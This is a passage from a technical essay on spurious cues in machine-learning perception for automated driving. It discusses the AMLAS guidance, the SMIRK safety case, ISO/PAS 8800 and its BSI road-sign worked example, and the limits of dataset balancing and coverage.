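AMLAS's strongest basis for a claim about cues is in the requirements stage, before the team has specified any data. Hawkins and colleagues use "emergent behaviour" for potential behaviour of the machine-learning component that could not be identified at the system level. If such behaviour may contribute to a hazard, AMLAS obliges the team to derive safety requirements to ensure that it does not arise. Reliance on crossings fits this description. Once the team has required a minimum recall away from crossings, the presence of a crossing becomes a stated dimension that the data must cover. The verification evidence must cover it too, along with the other relevant dimensions and their combinations.

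The duty applies only to behaviour that someone has identified. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose assessors found, during deployment, a hazardous condition that nobody had identified at the design stage. The system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and the assessors had to re-evaluate the original hazard analysis. The 2021 guidance gives an example of earlier discovery, in which a model scores lower than expected on the internal test data, and the developers find that it fails in bright sunlight and collect more sunlit images. This kind of discovery depends on a lower-than-expected score, and a cue that holds throughout the test data would not produce one.

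Balance offers another place for the claim. According to the notes in the 2021 guidance, a data set with equal classes may still be biased in critical features, and validation should report on the balance of features as well as classes. The example of the two warning signs shows that equal totals are not enough, so the requirement would have to concern the cue within each class. With invented figures, it could read:

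"In each data set, at least 30% of pedestrians SHALL be more than 10 metres from a crossing, and at least 30% of images with a crossing SHALL show nobody on it."

An assessor could check that in an afternoon, given the labels. Defending the 30% is harder. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson regard feature imbalance as easy to detect, but list its effect on a model's behaviour as an open challenge. A team working from the journal version also has less to cite, because Paterson and colleagues discuss balance only as the number of samples in each class.

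The team has the most freedom when choosing verification data. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect these data to try to break the model by looking for realistic ways it may fail. Paterson and colleagues add that the data need not be balanced or complete and should over-represent problematic cases. A verification team could therefore collect several hundred examples of people crossing between parked cars, even if such crossings are rare in the ODD.

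In the journal version's example, the verification team collects images at the extremes of the stated ranges, along with combinations known to trouble human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. It also uses a tool called DeepCert to find how much fog the model can tolerate. But the absence of a crossing doesn't make a person in plain view harder for a human driver to see, so experts asked what makes driving difficult are unlikely to mention it. The verification team therefore needs the cue list as well.

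The data generation log could expose one kind of spurious cue with little effort. In an example about overfitting, Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that learns to tell safe situations from hazardous ones. The developers have added simulated images, and a higher proportion of these are hazardous because real hazards are hard to film. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the model may fit the camera's noise or the simulator's image artefacts. They do not discuss a further risk, that the model could decide partly by whether an image looks simulated, since simulated images are more often hazardous. The log should show which images came from the simulator, so the team can tabulate source against label without inspecting the images.

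The same check would suit the journal version's road-sign example, where the team adds synthetic images because it has too few real ones taken in heavy rain. If some signs needed more synthetic images than others, the model could use the rendering as a cue to the sign.

### A full application: the SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents what its authors believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people outside the York team. SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. When the simulated radar reports an object on a collision course, a YOLOv5 camera model decides whether it is a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects unfamiliar objects. The ODD is deliberately limited to driving on a country road through open green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

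The team wrote 20 data requirements and organised them by the definitions in the York survey. The completeness requirements cover environmental conditions, types of pedestrian, walking speed, viewing angle, distance, occlusion and the effects of system failures. The balance requirements cover gender, age and the presence of negative examples (images that should not lead to a detection). None of the 20 concerns what stands behind or beside a pedestrian. A formal inspection of the system requirements led the team to add that the model must recognise pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. Expert review can therefore add dimensions, although here it added only properties of the person.

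Scripts generated all the images, from 4,928 scenarios with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape such as a cone or a cube. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team used no figure in more than one data set. The development data contain two men and a woman, while the verification data contain another woman, a child and a male construction worker. To validate the data, the team plotted the distances to the pedestrians, the positions and shapes of their bounding boxes, and the colours of the images. It also compared the mix of figures with Swedish population and accident statistics.

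The verification data comprise 208,884 images. These are the main results, before and after the anomaly detector has rejected what it finds unfamiliar:

| Measure | Limit | Camera model alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

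The verification team concluded that the complete component met every requirement. For the five-frame sequences, however, it met the limit used in the test but not the one in the written requirement.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, though too late to avoid a collision in two cases, and never braked for a shape. The 25 scenarios represent 2,430 combinations of six properties. The paper says they cover every pair of values, but they cannot, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of these. An assessor should therefore check how many combinations the tests cover, even when the dimensions are stated.

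The anomaly detector suppressed false detections but also caused more misses. Within 50 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. By the paper's breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of men, and the only man in the verification data is the construction worker. The scripts put each figure through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about 29,000 of the images within that range. On that estimate, the component missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The paper names children as the most troublesome group and shows that they meet the limits, but it doesn't report this calculation for the worker. The car braked in time in the four system tests that used him.

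The worker's clothes are part of what the detector should recognise, so they are not a spurious cue, but the example shows how the safety case could have revealed one. The weakness appears in the results because the team had kept the worker out of the development data. The team did not hold back any landscape in the same way. The images in all three data sets show the same kind of road through the same kind of fields, and the paper mentions almost no variation in the scenes except moving clouds. The team reports separate results for nine groups, none of which is defined by background.

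The team did find one unwanted shortcut. The simulator contains only what a script puts there, so an object on the road was nearly always a pedestrian. The team found that the model could tell people from simple shapes only after images of cylinders were added to the development data, where they made up 0.23% of the total. Even then, on the internal test data the camera model made 444 false detections within 80 metres, nearly all of them on cones and spheres. That is 0.42% of the 105,588 images, but only about 4,100 images had no pedestrian in them, and about one in ten of these produced a false detection. Apparently the model had partly learned to report whatever stood out against the fields. The anomaly detector then rejected all the shapes. The team discovered the problem because it had thought of putting shapes on the road, which amounts to having a cue list with one entry.

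The safety case cannot show whether the detector also relies on the green fields, since they never change. Such reliance might do no harm within the stated ODD, but it would matter if someone extended the ODD to a village street, and the SMIRK team suggests the system as a starting point for research on that kind of extension. The team's automated checks compare the colours of new images with those of the existing ones, so they might flag the village as different, but they would not show whether the detector could still find people there.

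Rendering artefacts are harder to rule out. A sharp edge around each simulated figure, for example, would appear in the development data, the verification data and the system tests. The data still meet the relevance requirement that images match those from the car's sensors, because the car and its camera are simulated too. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* lists as an unsolved problem how to demonstrate that synthetic data suit the real domain and not a quirk of the simulation. The SMIRK team claims safety only inside the simulator and warns against using the system in a real vehicle. It expects the data and deployment stages of the safety case to change the most for a real vehicle.

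A test of the background would be fairly easy to add. The scripts can reproduce every scenario exactly, so if the simulator offers a second landscape, the team could rerun the scenarios with a row of houses behind the same pedestrians and compare recall.

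## What does ISO/PAS 8800 require, and how does a worked example meet it?

ISO/PAS 8800 covers much of the same material as AMLAS, but it applies to series-production road vehicles and sets requirements that a manufacturer can claim to meet. Two of these requirements directly concern spurious cues. The team must search its datasets for weaknesses that could cause the system to violate a safety requirement, and gather evidence that the finished system has no unintended functionality or properties.

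BSI, the UK's national standards body, published a worked example a month after the PAS appeared. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the requirements for several development phases and applies them to a road-sign detector. Richard Hawkins was also lead author on the 2021 AMLAS guidance, and the use case shares its stop signs, 95% requirement and German images with the later journal version of AMLAS.

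### What the document leaves to each project

In the introduction to the PAS, ISO states that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce an AI system's residual risk to an acceptable level. ISO attributes this to the wide range of applications and the speed at which the technology changes. The PAS therefore concentrates on principles for building a project-specific assurance argument. A team that has followed every clause must still argue that its evidence is sufficient, and an assessor cannot expect the PAS to specify how much reliance on crossings is tolerable.

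Hazard analysis is also outside the scope of the PAS. Engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle, under ISO 21448 or under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety framework for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue that the PAS assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, and that existing standards do not explain how to do this for such a system. This matters for spurious cues because the AI team may receive only a single recall figure from the vehicle-level analysis, with no separate figure for pedestrians away from crossings.

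Some components may never receive this scrutiny, because ISO 26262 assigns no safety integrity level to a component if the combination of severity, exposure and controllability is low enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) argue that such components can still be hazardous. Their example is a perception module that decides whether a car is on a motorway, where the driver may use a hands-off mode. If the car is on a similar road next to the motorway, the module may wrongly offer the mode. In addition to a minimum accuracy of 99%, they derive a requirement that the module's accuracy vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. Together these limits resemble the subdomain version of the claim about cues (version B), and a team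 could add "with and without a motorway alongside" to the list of conditions.

ISO has decided to revise the PAS, which reached stage 90.92 (to be revised) on 10 February 2026. The 2024 edition remains published. In March, ISO abandoned a proposal to revise it as another PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI. Later parts are to refine these for particular methods such as machine learning, so any detailed treatment of spurious cues would probably belong there.

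ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. ISO/TS 5083, a specification for these systems, was still a draft in December 2024. In June 2026, ISO began a technical report on applying the PAS to automotive use cases.

### The dataset lifecycle and its safety analysis

Clause 11 of the PAS deals with data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Qualcomm, explains the PAS's dataset lifecycle as a V-shaped sequence. The team writes requirements for the dataset, designs it, and then collects and labels the data. Next, the team verifies that the dataset meets the requirements and validates that it suits its intended use. After release, the team maintains the dataset as roads and vehicles change.

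A dataset can pass verification and still contain a spurious cue. Suppose the dataset requirements specify 10,000 pedestrians in daylight, and nearly all the pedestrians collected stand on crossings. The dataset passes verification because it meets the requirements. Validation could expose the problem, because a dataset with almost nobody away from crossings is a poor basis for judging a detector meant for ordinary city streets.

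Dataset safety analysis runs alongside the requirements, design and collection steps. It takes up about six of the clause's sixteen pages in the published table of contents, more than any other part. According to Hawkins's restatement of the requirement, the team must identify possible insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes and whether they could violate the AI safety requirements. The dataset requirements must then address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures.

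For the crossing cue, the analysis could run as follows:

- Insufficiency: 98% of the pedestrians in the data stand on crossings.
- Root cause: the collection team parked its cars near crossings because it could film many pedestrians there.
- Possible violation: a detector that relies on crossings would fall below the required recall where one pedestrian in five crosses elsewhere.
- Countermeasure: film people crossing between junctions, and require a minimum number of them in each dataset.

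This goes further than the AMLAS data argument, which a team can complete truthfully even if its data make the model more likely to rely on crossings. The PAS calls for the team to identify what in the data could make the model fail, and the team can list crossings even if the safety requirement never mentions them.

The analysis still depends on someone thinking of the crossing. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four methods for it:

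- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data, which might lead to "fewer pedestrians away from crossings". The traditional list of guide words also includes "as well as", a natural prompt for asking what else appears in the image with the pedestrian.
- Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard. An analyst who starts from a collision halfway along a block has a good chance of arriving at the missing data, but has to choose that collision first.
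- Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from possible faults, such as a labelling error or an omitted scenario. It can miss interactions between faults.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe control actions in the whole system, including its training process. It produces many scenarios, and the team must decide which deserve attention.

Engineers can carry out all four methods in a meeting room, without analysing the images statistically. The methods are therefore better suited to cues that people can imagine, such as crossings and trees, than to the unnatural edge around a simulated figure.

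Abbaspour and colleagues list spurious correlations among the challenges of verification and validation because these correlations cause errors that are hard to predict from the training data. Their three worked dataset requirements do not address them. The requirements are at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test data, at least 10,000 images with complete annotations, and pedestrians with no more than 70% of the body hidden. A dataset with every pedestrian on a crossing could meet all three. Their example of "error guessing", in which experts use experience to propose likely failures, comes closer to addressing spurious correlations. An expert suspects that the model will mistake shadows for obstacles, so the team creates synthetic images and collects real ones to test it. The same procedure would work for crossings once someone suspected that the model relied on them.

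### Nine dataset properties

The PAS also requires the team to identify safety-related properties of its datasets and use them throughout the lifecycle. Abbaspour and colleagues report nine such properties. The middle column below summarises the evidence they look for when assessing a dataset, and the last column applies each property to spurious cues.

| Property | Evidence | Would a spurious cue violate it? |
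|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks and measured label errors | No, since every label can be right |
| Completeness | Coverage targets for inputs and scenarios | Yes, if the targets include cases without the cue and the data lack them |
| Correctness | A match between the data and the real phenomenon | Yes for unrealistic rain, but not for a real crossing |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data and checks for leakage | Not by itself, but a poor split can hide it |
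| Integrity | Controls against corruption and processing errors | Yes, if processing leaves a trace that goes with the label |
| Representativeness | A comparison of the data's distribution with the ODD | Yes, if the cue goes with the object more often in the data than on the road |
| Temporality | Plans for ageing, drift and updates | Yes, if the association has weakened since collection |
| Traceability | Records of how people made and used the data | No, but the records can help to find the cue |
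| Verifiability | Objective checks that a computer can run | No, but such checks can measure a suspected cue |

Representativeness comes closest to prohibiting spurious correlations, but it still allows some. If 98% of pedestrians in the data stand on crossings but only 80% of those in the ODD do, the data are unrepresentative. If wildlife warning signs appear among trees as often in the data as on the roads, the data are representative, but the model can still use the trees as a cue. Completeness could justify collecting more examples of these signs among houses if the coverage targets include houses.

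The nine properties do not include relevance or balance, which are two of the four AMLAS criteria. Representativeness covers most of what relevance covers, and correctness covers part of the rest. The BSI use case still organises its data requirements by the four AMLAS criteria. That may well be acceptable, because Abbaspour and colleagues note that projects can identify further properties, but the example therefore has no requirement for independence.

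Independence means that information does not leak from one dataset into another. Abbaspour and colleagues say it is violated, for example, by splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test data, or by collecting all the data on the same streets. They describe leakage as a spurious relationship between the input and the answer that arises from how the data is collected or split. They also report a study of two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test data revisit the same places. Mapping models scored significantly worse when the training and test data came from different places.

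A geographical split can therefore reveal that a model has learned particular streets, but if the people in the new streets are also on crossings, it will not reveal that the model relies on crossings.

A team that buys or downloads a dataset may receive little evidence on the properties that matter most here. Abbaspour and colleagues assessed nine works, including public driving datasets, simulators, two studies of datasets and a validation tool. All nine provided explicit evidence of traceability and verifiability, but none provided it for representativeness. Only the leakage study provided it for independence, and only a survey of datasets of unusual events provided it for completeness. A team can therefore know where its images came from but not how often the pedestrians in them stand on crossings.

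### Evidence that nothing unintended is present

Meeting the data requirements can make a model less likely to rely on spurious cues, but it cannot establish what the trained model does. The verification requirements are more useful for that. As Hawkins restates them, the team must provide evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements and evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties".

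In conventional software, engineers can look for unrequired code, for example by checking which lines the tests never execute. A detector has no separate code for crossings, because the same weights contribute to many detections. Abbaspour and colleagues consider coverage measures of limited use for judging an AI system over its whole input space. The team therefore needs another way to look for unintended properties.

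Reliance on crossings would normally count as an unintended property, because nobody asked for a detector that finds clearly visible people only on crossings. But a developer could reply that the detector should use context, or that the specification never prohibited it. The team can't settle whether the reliance is unintended until it has written down its intentions. The cue list could therefore state what each cue may be used for. For example, it could permit the detector to use crossings to find people who are mostly hidden.

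Hawkins mentions that context could also be used outside the detector, with the vehicle estimating from its GPS position how likely a stop sign is at that location and combining this estimate with the detector's output. Developers could then inspect, change and test the explicit estimate separately. This does not prevent the detector from learning its own contextual cues, but it weakens the argument that the detector needs them.

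Once the team has written a limit for a listed cue into the safety requirements, it can test conformity to that limit. The duty concerning unintended properties gives the team a reason to search for unlisted cues as well. This duty requires confidence, which is more realistic than proof, but Hawkins does not specify a level of confidence or a minimum search that would satisfy it.

The prescribed methods for deriving test cases can help with the search. They include error guessing, boundary value analysis and equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that should produce similar behaviour. A tester who puts all pedestrians at 30 metres in daylight into one class assumes that the crossing makes no difference. If the detector relies on crossings, that class is invalid, and a few tests from it could be misleading. The tester should split the class for every cue on the list.

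A team that finds its model relies on a spurious cue must also report it. According to Hawkins, the AI developers must tell the vehicle-level process about any safety requirement that the system meets for only part of its input space. The known insufficiencies and the matching subdomains form a separate work product. An entry might read "Recall below 95% for pedestrians more than 10 metres from a crossing", and the vehicle's designers could respond by lowering the speed, adding a sensor or narrowing the ODD.

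Priyadershi (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, derives a stricter requirement from the clauses on safety analysis. Clause 6.7 describes how causes lead to effects in an AI system, and Priyadershi connects this model to the mandatory analysis in clause 13.3. On this reading, evidence about causes has to come from interventions or counterfactuals. A correlation between crossings and detections would not be enough, so the team would have to change the crossing and observe the result. This is one interpretation of the PAS, and Priyadershi acknowledges that engineers also use "causal" for any well-reasoned account. The interpretation suits the question of spurious cues, since parked cars could also produce such a correlation.

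The PAS also points to techniques for looking inside the model. Annex G of the August 2024 draft listed "verifying feature selection", "attention or saliency maps" and "interpretable latent features" among the training safety measures. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, and latent features are the quantities a model computes internally. The draft gave these topics little space, with the entries on feature selection and saliency maps beginning on the same page. The annex is informative, which in an ISO document means it contains no requirements. A team can cite it as a reason to try such techniques, but cannot claim that using them satisfies the duty on unintended properties.

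### The BSI road-sign example

Hawkins shows what a team might produce in practice. The detector has to recognise signs on UK roads, but the team collected its images in Germany. There are about 52,000 images in 43 classes, and the team set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. Five requirements, DR1 to DR5, govern the data:

| Data requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Confirmed that the German camera had comparable performance and the same resolution |
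| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed images with other signs |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Trained the labelling staff and checked random samples |
| DR4: every sign has the same number of samples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
| DR5: samples cover every viable combination of six features | Added synthetic images because too few showed heavy rain |

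The six features are rain, fog and glare, with four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage, with three each. Hawkins explains completeness as the presence of these features for all classes, so the number of cells to fill is

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 43 = 1,728 × 43 = 74,304.

The 52,000 images average only 0.7 per cell. The team can exclude impossible combinations because of the word "viable", but even if half the cells were impossible, the average would be 1.4. The team would need about 743,000 images to put ten in every cell.

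Only one cell in 64 is free of rain, fog and glare. A team that tried to fill the others evenly would soon run out of suitable photographs and have to produce many of the images artificially. DR5 therefore gives the team a reason to add synthetic images, which can contain spurious cues of their own. In the example, the team used mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare.

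### Which cues would survive the checks

One cue that could pass is the side of the road. Most signs stand to the right of the traffic they address in Germany, where people drive on the right, and to the left in the UK. A detector trained on the German images could learn to rely on having the road to a sign's left and a verge or pavement to its right, which is usually reversed on UK roads. Hawkins intends DR1 to cover things like the camera's mounting position, but the recorded check covers only performance and resolution. Mirroring the images would remove the cue, but it would also reverse the lettering on stop signs and turn left arrows into right arrows.

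The surroundings of particular signs could also mislead the detector. DR2 removes German signs that the UK does not use, but keeps the German street backgrounds in images of the remaining signs. A round sign reading 50 remains because both countries use it. In Germany it means 50 km/h, the usual limit in towns, and in the UK it means 50 mph, which is too fast for most town streets. If most of the German examples are in or near towns, a model could associate the number with buildings and then do worse on the open roads where the sign appears in the UK.

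The team's method of meeting DR4 might even strengthen a cue. After the merger, the wildlife class contains signs with different pictures under the same label. If all these signs stand on wooded rural roads, the trees are one of the few things the images have in common besides the sign's shape and border. When the team reduces the number of speed-limit signs, it could weaken cues by keeping the images that make the backgrounds more varied within each class.

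Generator artefacts could also act as a spurious cue. Suppose the team needs 100 images of each sign in heavy rain, but has only 90 real ones of sign A and 10 of sign B, so it generates 10 of A and 90 of B. A model that could detect only whether an image was generated could then classify 90% of these images correctly. The team checks random samples of the generated images for relevance and accuracy, but a person may not notice a faint pattern that a neural network can detect. Besides tabulating the synthetic images by class, the team could pass some of the real images through the generator with little or no added rain, so that the artefacts no longer indicate the class.

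To save time and money, the team starts from the weights of a detector developed for an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the two driving environments. But the weights may carry spurious cues from the truck's training data, which DR1 to DR5 do not examine. An assessor could argue that the truck's images are among the datasets used in development, so the lifecycle requirements apply to them.

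The model selection offers little protection against spurious cues. The team trains many candidates, keeps those that meet the requirements on the internal test data, and selects one for its balance between missed and false detections. The internal test data come from the same German collection, so the results of Sielemann and colleagues suggest that the selection could even favour a model that uses the background. The use case also describes the data split only by class. Unless the team also separated the images by place, photographs of the same sign on the same street could be in both the development and the test data.

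Verification is more demanding. As in the journal version of AMLAS, a separate team collects images of extreme and difficult conditions, altering existing images where it cannot obtain real ones, and tests how much fog the model can tolerate. The chosen model keeps the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. This test design is useful because it changes one feature of an image and keeps the sign the same. The use case applies it only to conditions that make a sign harder to see, but a team could replace the trees behind a sign in the same way.

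The use case does not mention any verification images from the UK. A few hundred photographs of signs on British roads would test for reliance on the side of the road, the street furniture and the surroundings together, even if the team had not suspected any of them. A drop in recall would show that there was a gap in the German data, though not which cue was responsible.

Hawkins notes that the example does not address every requirement of the PAS and covers only one iteration, whereas a full development would revisit earlier steps in response to verification findings. The example restates the requirement on unintended functionality and properties but describes no test specifically for it. Further iterations would help with spurious cues only if a test could fail because the model relied on one, but the tests in the example focus on weather, light, obscuration and damage.

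## If the data meet their requirements, can the model still learn a spurious cue?

A team that has met its data requirements may want to argue from the data alone that its detector does not rely on crossings. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The team has recorded which frames show a crossing.
2. In the data, crossings are unrelated to pedestrians.
3. Training therefore gives the model no reason to use crossings.
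4. The model therefore does not use crossings.

An assessor can check the first two steps by inspecting and counting. The other two steps are inferences about what training does, and they can be wrong even when every count is correct.

### Whether the cue is on record

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, requirements for large driving datasets usually cover the labels and the collection conditions, such as country, weather and light. Crossings are recorded only if somebody adds them.

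The record also has to describe the right thing. A frame can show a crossing in the foreground and a pedestrian 30 metres beyond it. A detector judges each part of the image separately, so the team needs to know whether each pedestrian is on a crossing, and not only whether the frame contains one. (The examples below treat whole frames, to keep the arithmetic short.)

Most datasets are too large for people to label every cue by hand, and automatic labels contain errors. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a detector to find people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. A person checked 200 of the results and found mistakes in 17.5% of them. The study's gender classifier sometimes based its label on clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

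A crossing labeller that used context in this way could mislead the team about how strongly crossings are associated with pedestrians. Suppose crossings appear in exactly half of the frames with pedestrians and half of those without, but the labeller finds 90% of the crossings in the first group and 70% in the second. The labeller will then record crossings in 45% of the frames with pedestrians and 35% of those without. If the team balanced the data using these labels, crossings would become less common in frames with pedestrians than in frames without.

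Records also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers and concluded that documented requirements for automotive perception often fall behind changes in models and sensors. For example, a sharper camera might make the lettering on a bus shelter legible, and a list of cues written for the old camera would not include the lettering.

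### Measuring the association and removing it

Suppose the labels are correct and the team counts 20,000 frames:

| | Crossing | No crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| No pedestrian | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Every combination is present, and the rarest has 1,000 frames, so the data would pass a check of coverage. But the odds of a crossing are 4 to 1 when there is a pedestrian and 1 to 9 when there isn't, which gives an odds ratio of

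(8,000 / 2,000) ÷ (1,000 / 9,000) = 36.

If crossings and pedestrians were unrelated, the ratio would be 1. The rule "crossing means pedestrian" is right in 17,000 of the 20,000 frames, or 85%, without using any information from the pedestrian itself.

The simplest remedy is to keep 1,000 frames from each cell. The rule is then right only half the time, but the team has discarded 16,000 frames. It can instead keep them all and weight each frame during training. The weight is the number of frames expected in that cell if crossings and pedestrians were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The expected number of empty crossings is 10,000 × 9,000 / 20,000 = 4,500, so each of the 1,000 frames showing one gets a weight of 4.5. Frames with pedestrians on crossings get a weight of 0.56. Weighting also reduces the rule's accuracy to 50%, but it gives anything unusual about the empty crossings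 more influence on training. If one crew filmed most of them on a Sunday morning, the model could learn closed shops as a new cue.

Rebalancing has had mixed results. *When More is Less* (2023) pooled data from pairs of hospitals with different disease rates, so a model could use signs of the hospital as a cue to the disease. Equalising the rates often improved performance in the worst group but sometimes did not, contrary to earlier papers that had called balancing sufficient. The failures were partly due to the data that balancing discarded, since balancing helped more consistently when the compared training sets were the same size.

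### Whether a balanced cue is a useless cue

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether balancing the training data stops a model from relying on a spurious cue. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, replacing the top of each image with red or blue noise whose colour predicted the answer in most images. They then balanced the data so that colour no longer predicted the answer, trained again, and repeated this with two complications. All the scores below come from test images in which the added cues did not predict the answer.

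| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour goes with the answer | 72% | 38% |
| Colour balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Colour balanced, second cue left unbalanced | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, but the answer also affects the colour | 67% | 0% |

In the simple case, balancing the colour worked very well. The researchers could not recover the colour from the network's late internal activations at better than chance. Balancing the colour had no effect on the second cue, a green cross in one corner or the other.

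In the last row, the researchers balanced a hidden yes/no factor against the answer, but the noise was one colour if either the factor or the answer was "yes", and the other colour only if both were "no", so the second colour still meant that the answer was "no". Something similar could happen on a street. Traffic stops for pedestrians and often slows at crossings even when nobody is there, so moving traffic suggests that there is neither a pedestrian nor a crossing. Even if a team balanced crossings against pedestrians, moving traffic would still indicate that no pedestrian was present, and a detector that relied on this cue could miss someone who stepped out in front of moving cars.

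Schrouff and colleagues also give conditions under which balancing is enough, which amount to three for a pedestrian detector. First, in the balanced data, the rest of the image must add no information about the label beyond what the pedestrian's own pixels provide. Second, among frames with the same label, those pixels must not depend on the crossing. Third, training must produce a model close to the best one. The first condition fails whenever another cue remains, which a team can rarely rule out on a real street. The second fails when parked cars hide people mid-block.

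In their test on photographs, balancing helped only partly. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 31% to 67%, still below the overall accuracy of 84%. Based on further experiments, the researchers suspect that another, unidentified factor accounts for the remaining gap.

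### Cues that predict only together

Suppose the team responds to its first table by staging pedestrians away from crossings. For safety it does this at night on a closed road. It also films empty crossings at night, when few people are about, and ends up with these frames:

| | Day, crossing | Day, no crossing | Night, crossing | Night, no crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |
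| No pedestrian | 500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 |

Half of the frames in each row show a crossing, and half were taken at night. Each cue on its own has an odds ratio of exactly 1, so a team that checked its cues one at a time would find nothing wrong. Yet the rule "a pedestrian is present if the frame shows a crossing by day or no crossing at night" is right 90% of the time. A detector that learned this rule would tend to miss people who cross mid-block in daylight, which is the failure the staging was meant to prevent.

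Even a small network can exploit such a combination. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) divided handwritten digits into two groups and coloured three corner pixels white or black. Each pixel was white equally often in both groups. But the digit belonged to one particular group 80% of the time when both left-hand corners were white, and 94% of the time when all three corners were white. In the trained network's predictions, these figures rose to 92% and 100%. Measures computed for each pixel separately showed no increase.

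Photographs contain similar patterns. In imSitu, a dataset of everyday activities, Zhao and colleagues found that "unloading" and "indoors" each appeared more often with men, but the two together appeared more often with women. They also found that methods for reducing bias from single attributes can increase bias from combinations of attributes.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every combination would go too far. Their examples come from language. In the four phrases "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", each word appears equally often with positive and negative meaning, so only the word pairs show which meaning applies. Balancing the pairs as well would leave a model nothing to learn.

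The argument is weaker for pedestrians, because a team can balance everything around the person without changing the legs and head. It does apply to automatic filters that discard examples that are easy for another model, because such a filter would also discard clear views of pedestrians if it removed enough examples.

Safety engineers have a way of counting combinations. Under *t*-way combinatorial coverage, every combination of values of any *t* cues must appear in the data at least once. For 20 yes/no cues, the numbers are:

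| Level | Calculation | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 pairs × 4 | 760 |
| Triples | 1,140 triples × 8 | 9,120 |
| All cues together | 2²⁰ | 1,048,576 |

Eight well-chosen frames could achieve pairwise coverage by filling all 760 cells, since each frame fills one cell for each of the 190 pairs. Full coverage is infeasible because 20,000 frames could fill at most 2% of its cells.

But complete coverage does not rule out spurious cues, as the day-and-night table shows. Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning tools that choose routes to maximise joint coverage of the required conditions with as little driving as possible. These tools choose routes that fill the cells, whether or not pedestrians are equally common in each.

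To look for joint cues, the team has to compare the share of pedestrians from cell to cell. With 20 cues and 20,000 frames, this takes 400,000 labels. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 760 cells would also produce about 38 false alarms, and testing 9,120 cells would produce about 456. A manageable plan would be to check all the pairs, and to check triples only where someone can explain how data collection might have linked the cues, as with the staged pedestrians.

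### Models that score alike and behave differently

Even if crossings offer no advantage in the data, alone or in combination, the model may still use them. Balancing removes the reward for using the cue but may not add a penalty. Suppose a detector recognises people by their legs in clear frames and uses the crossing only when the legs are blurred. If the data contain no blurred frames, this detector scores the same as one that never uses crossings, and nothing in training favours one over the other.

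This is a case of underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

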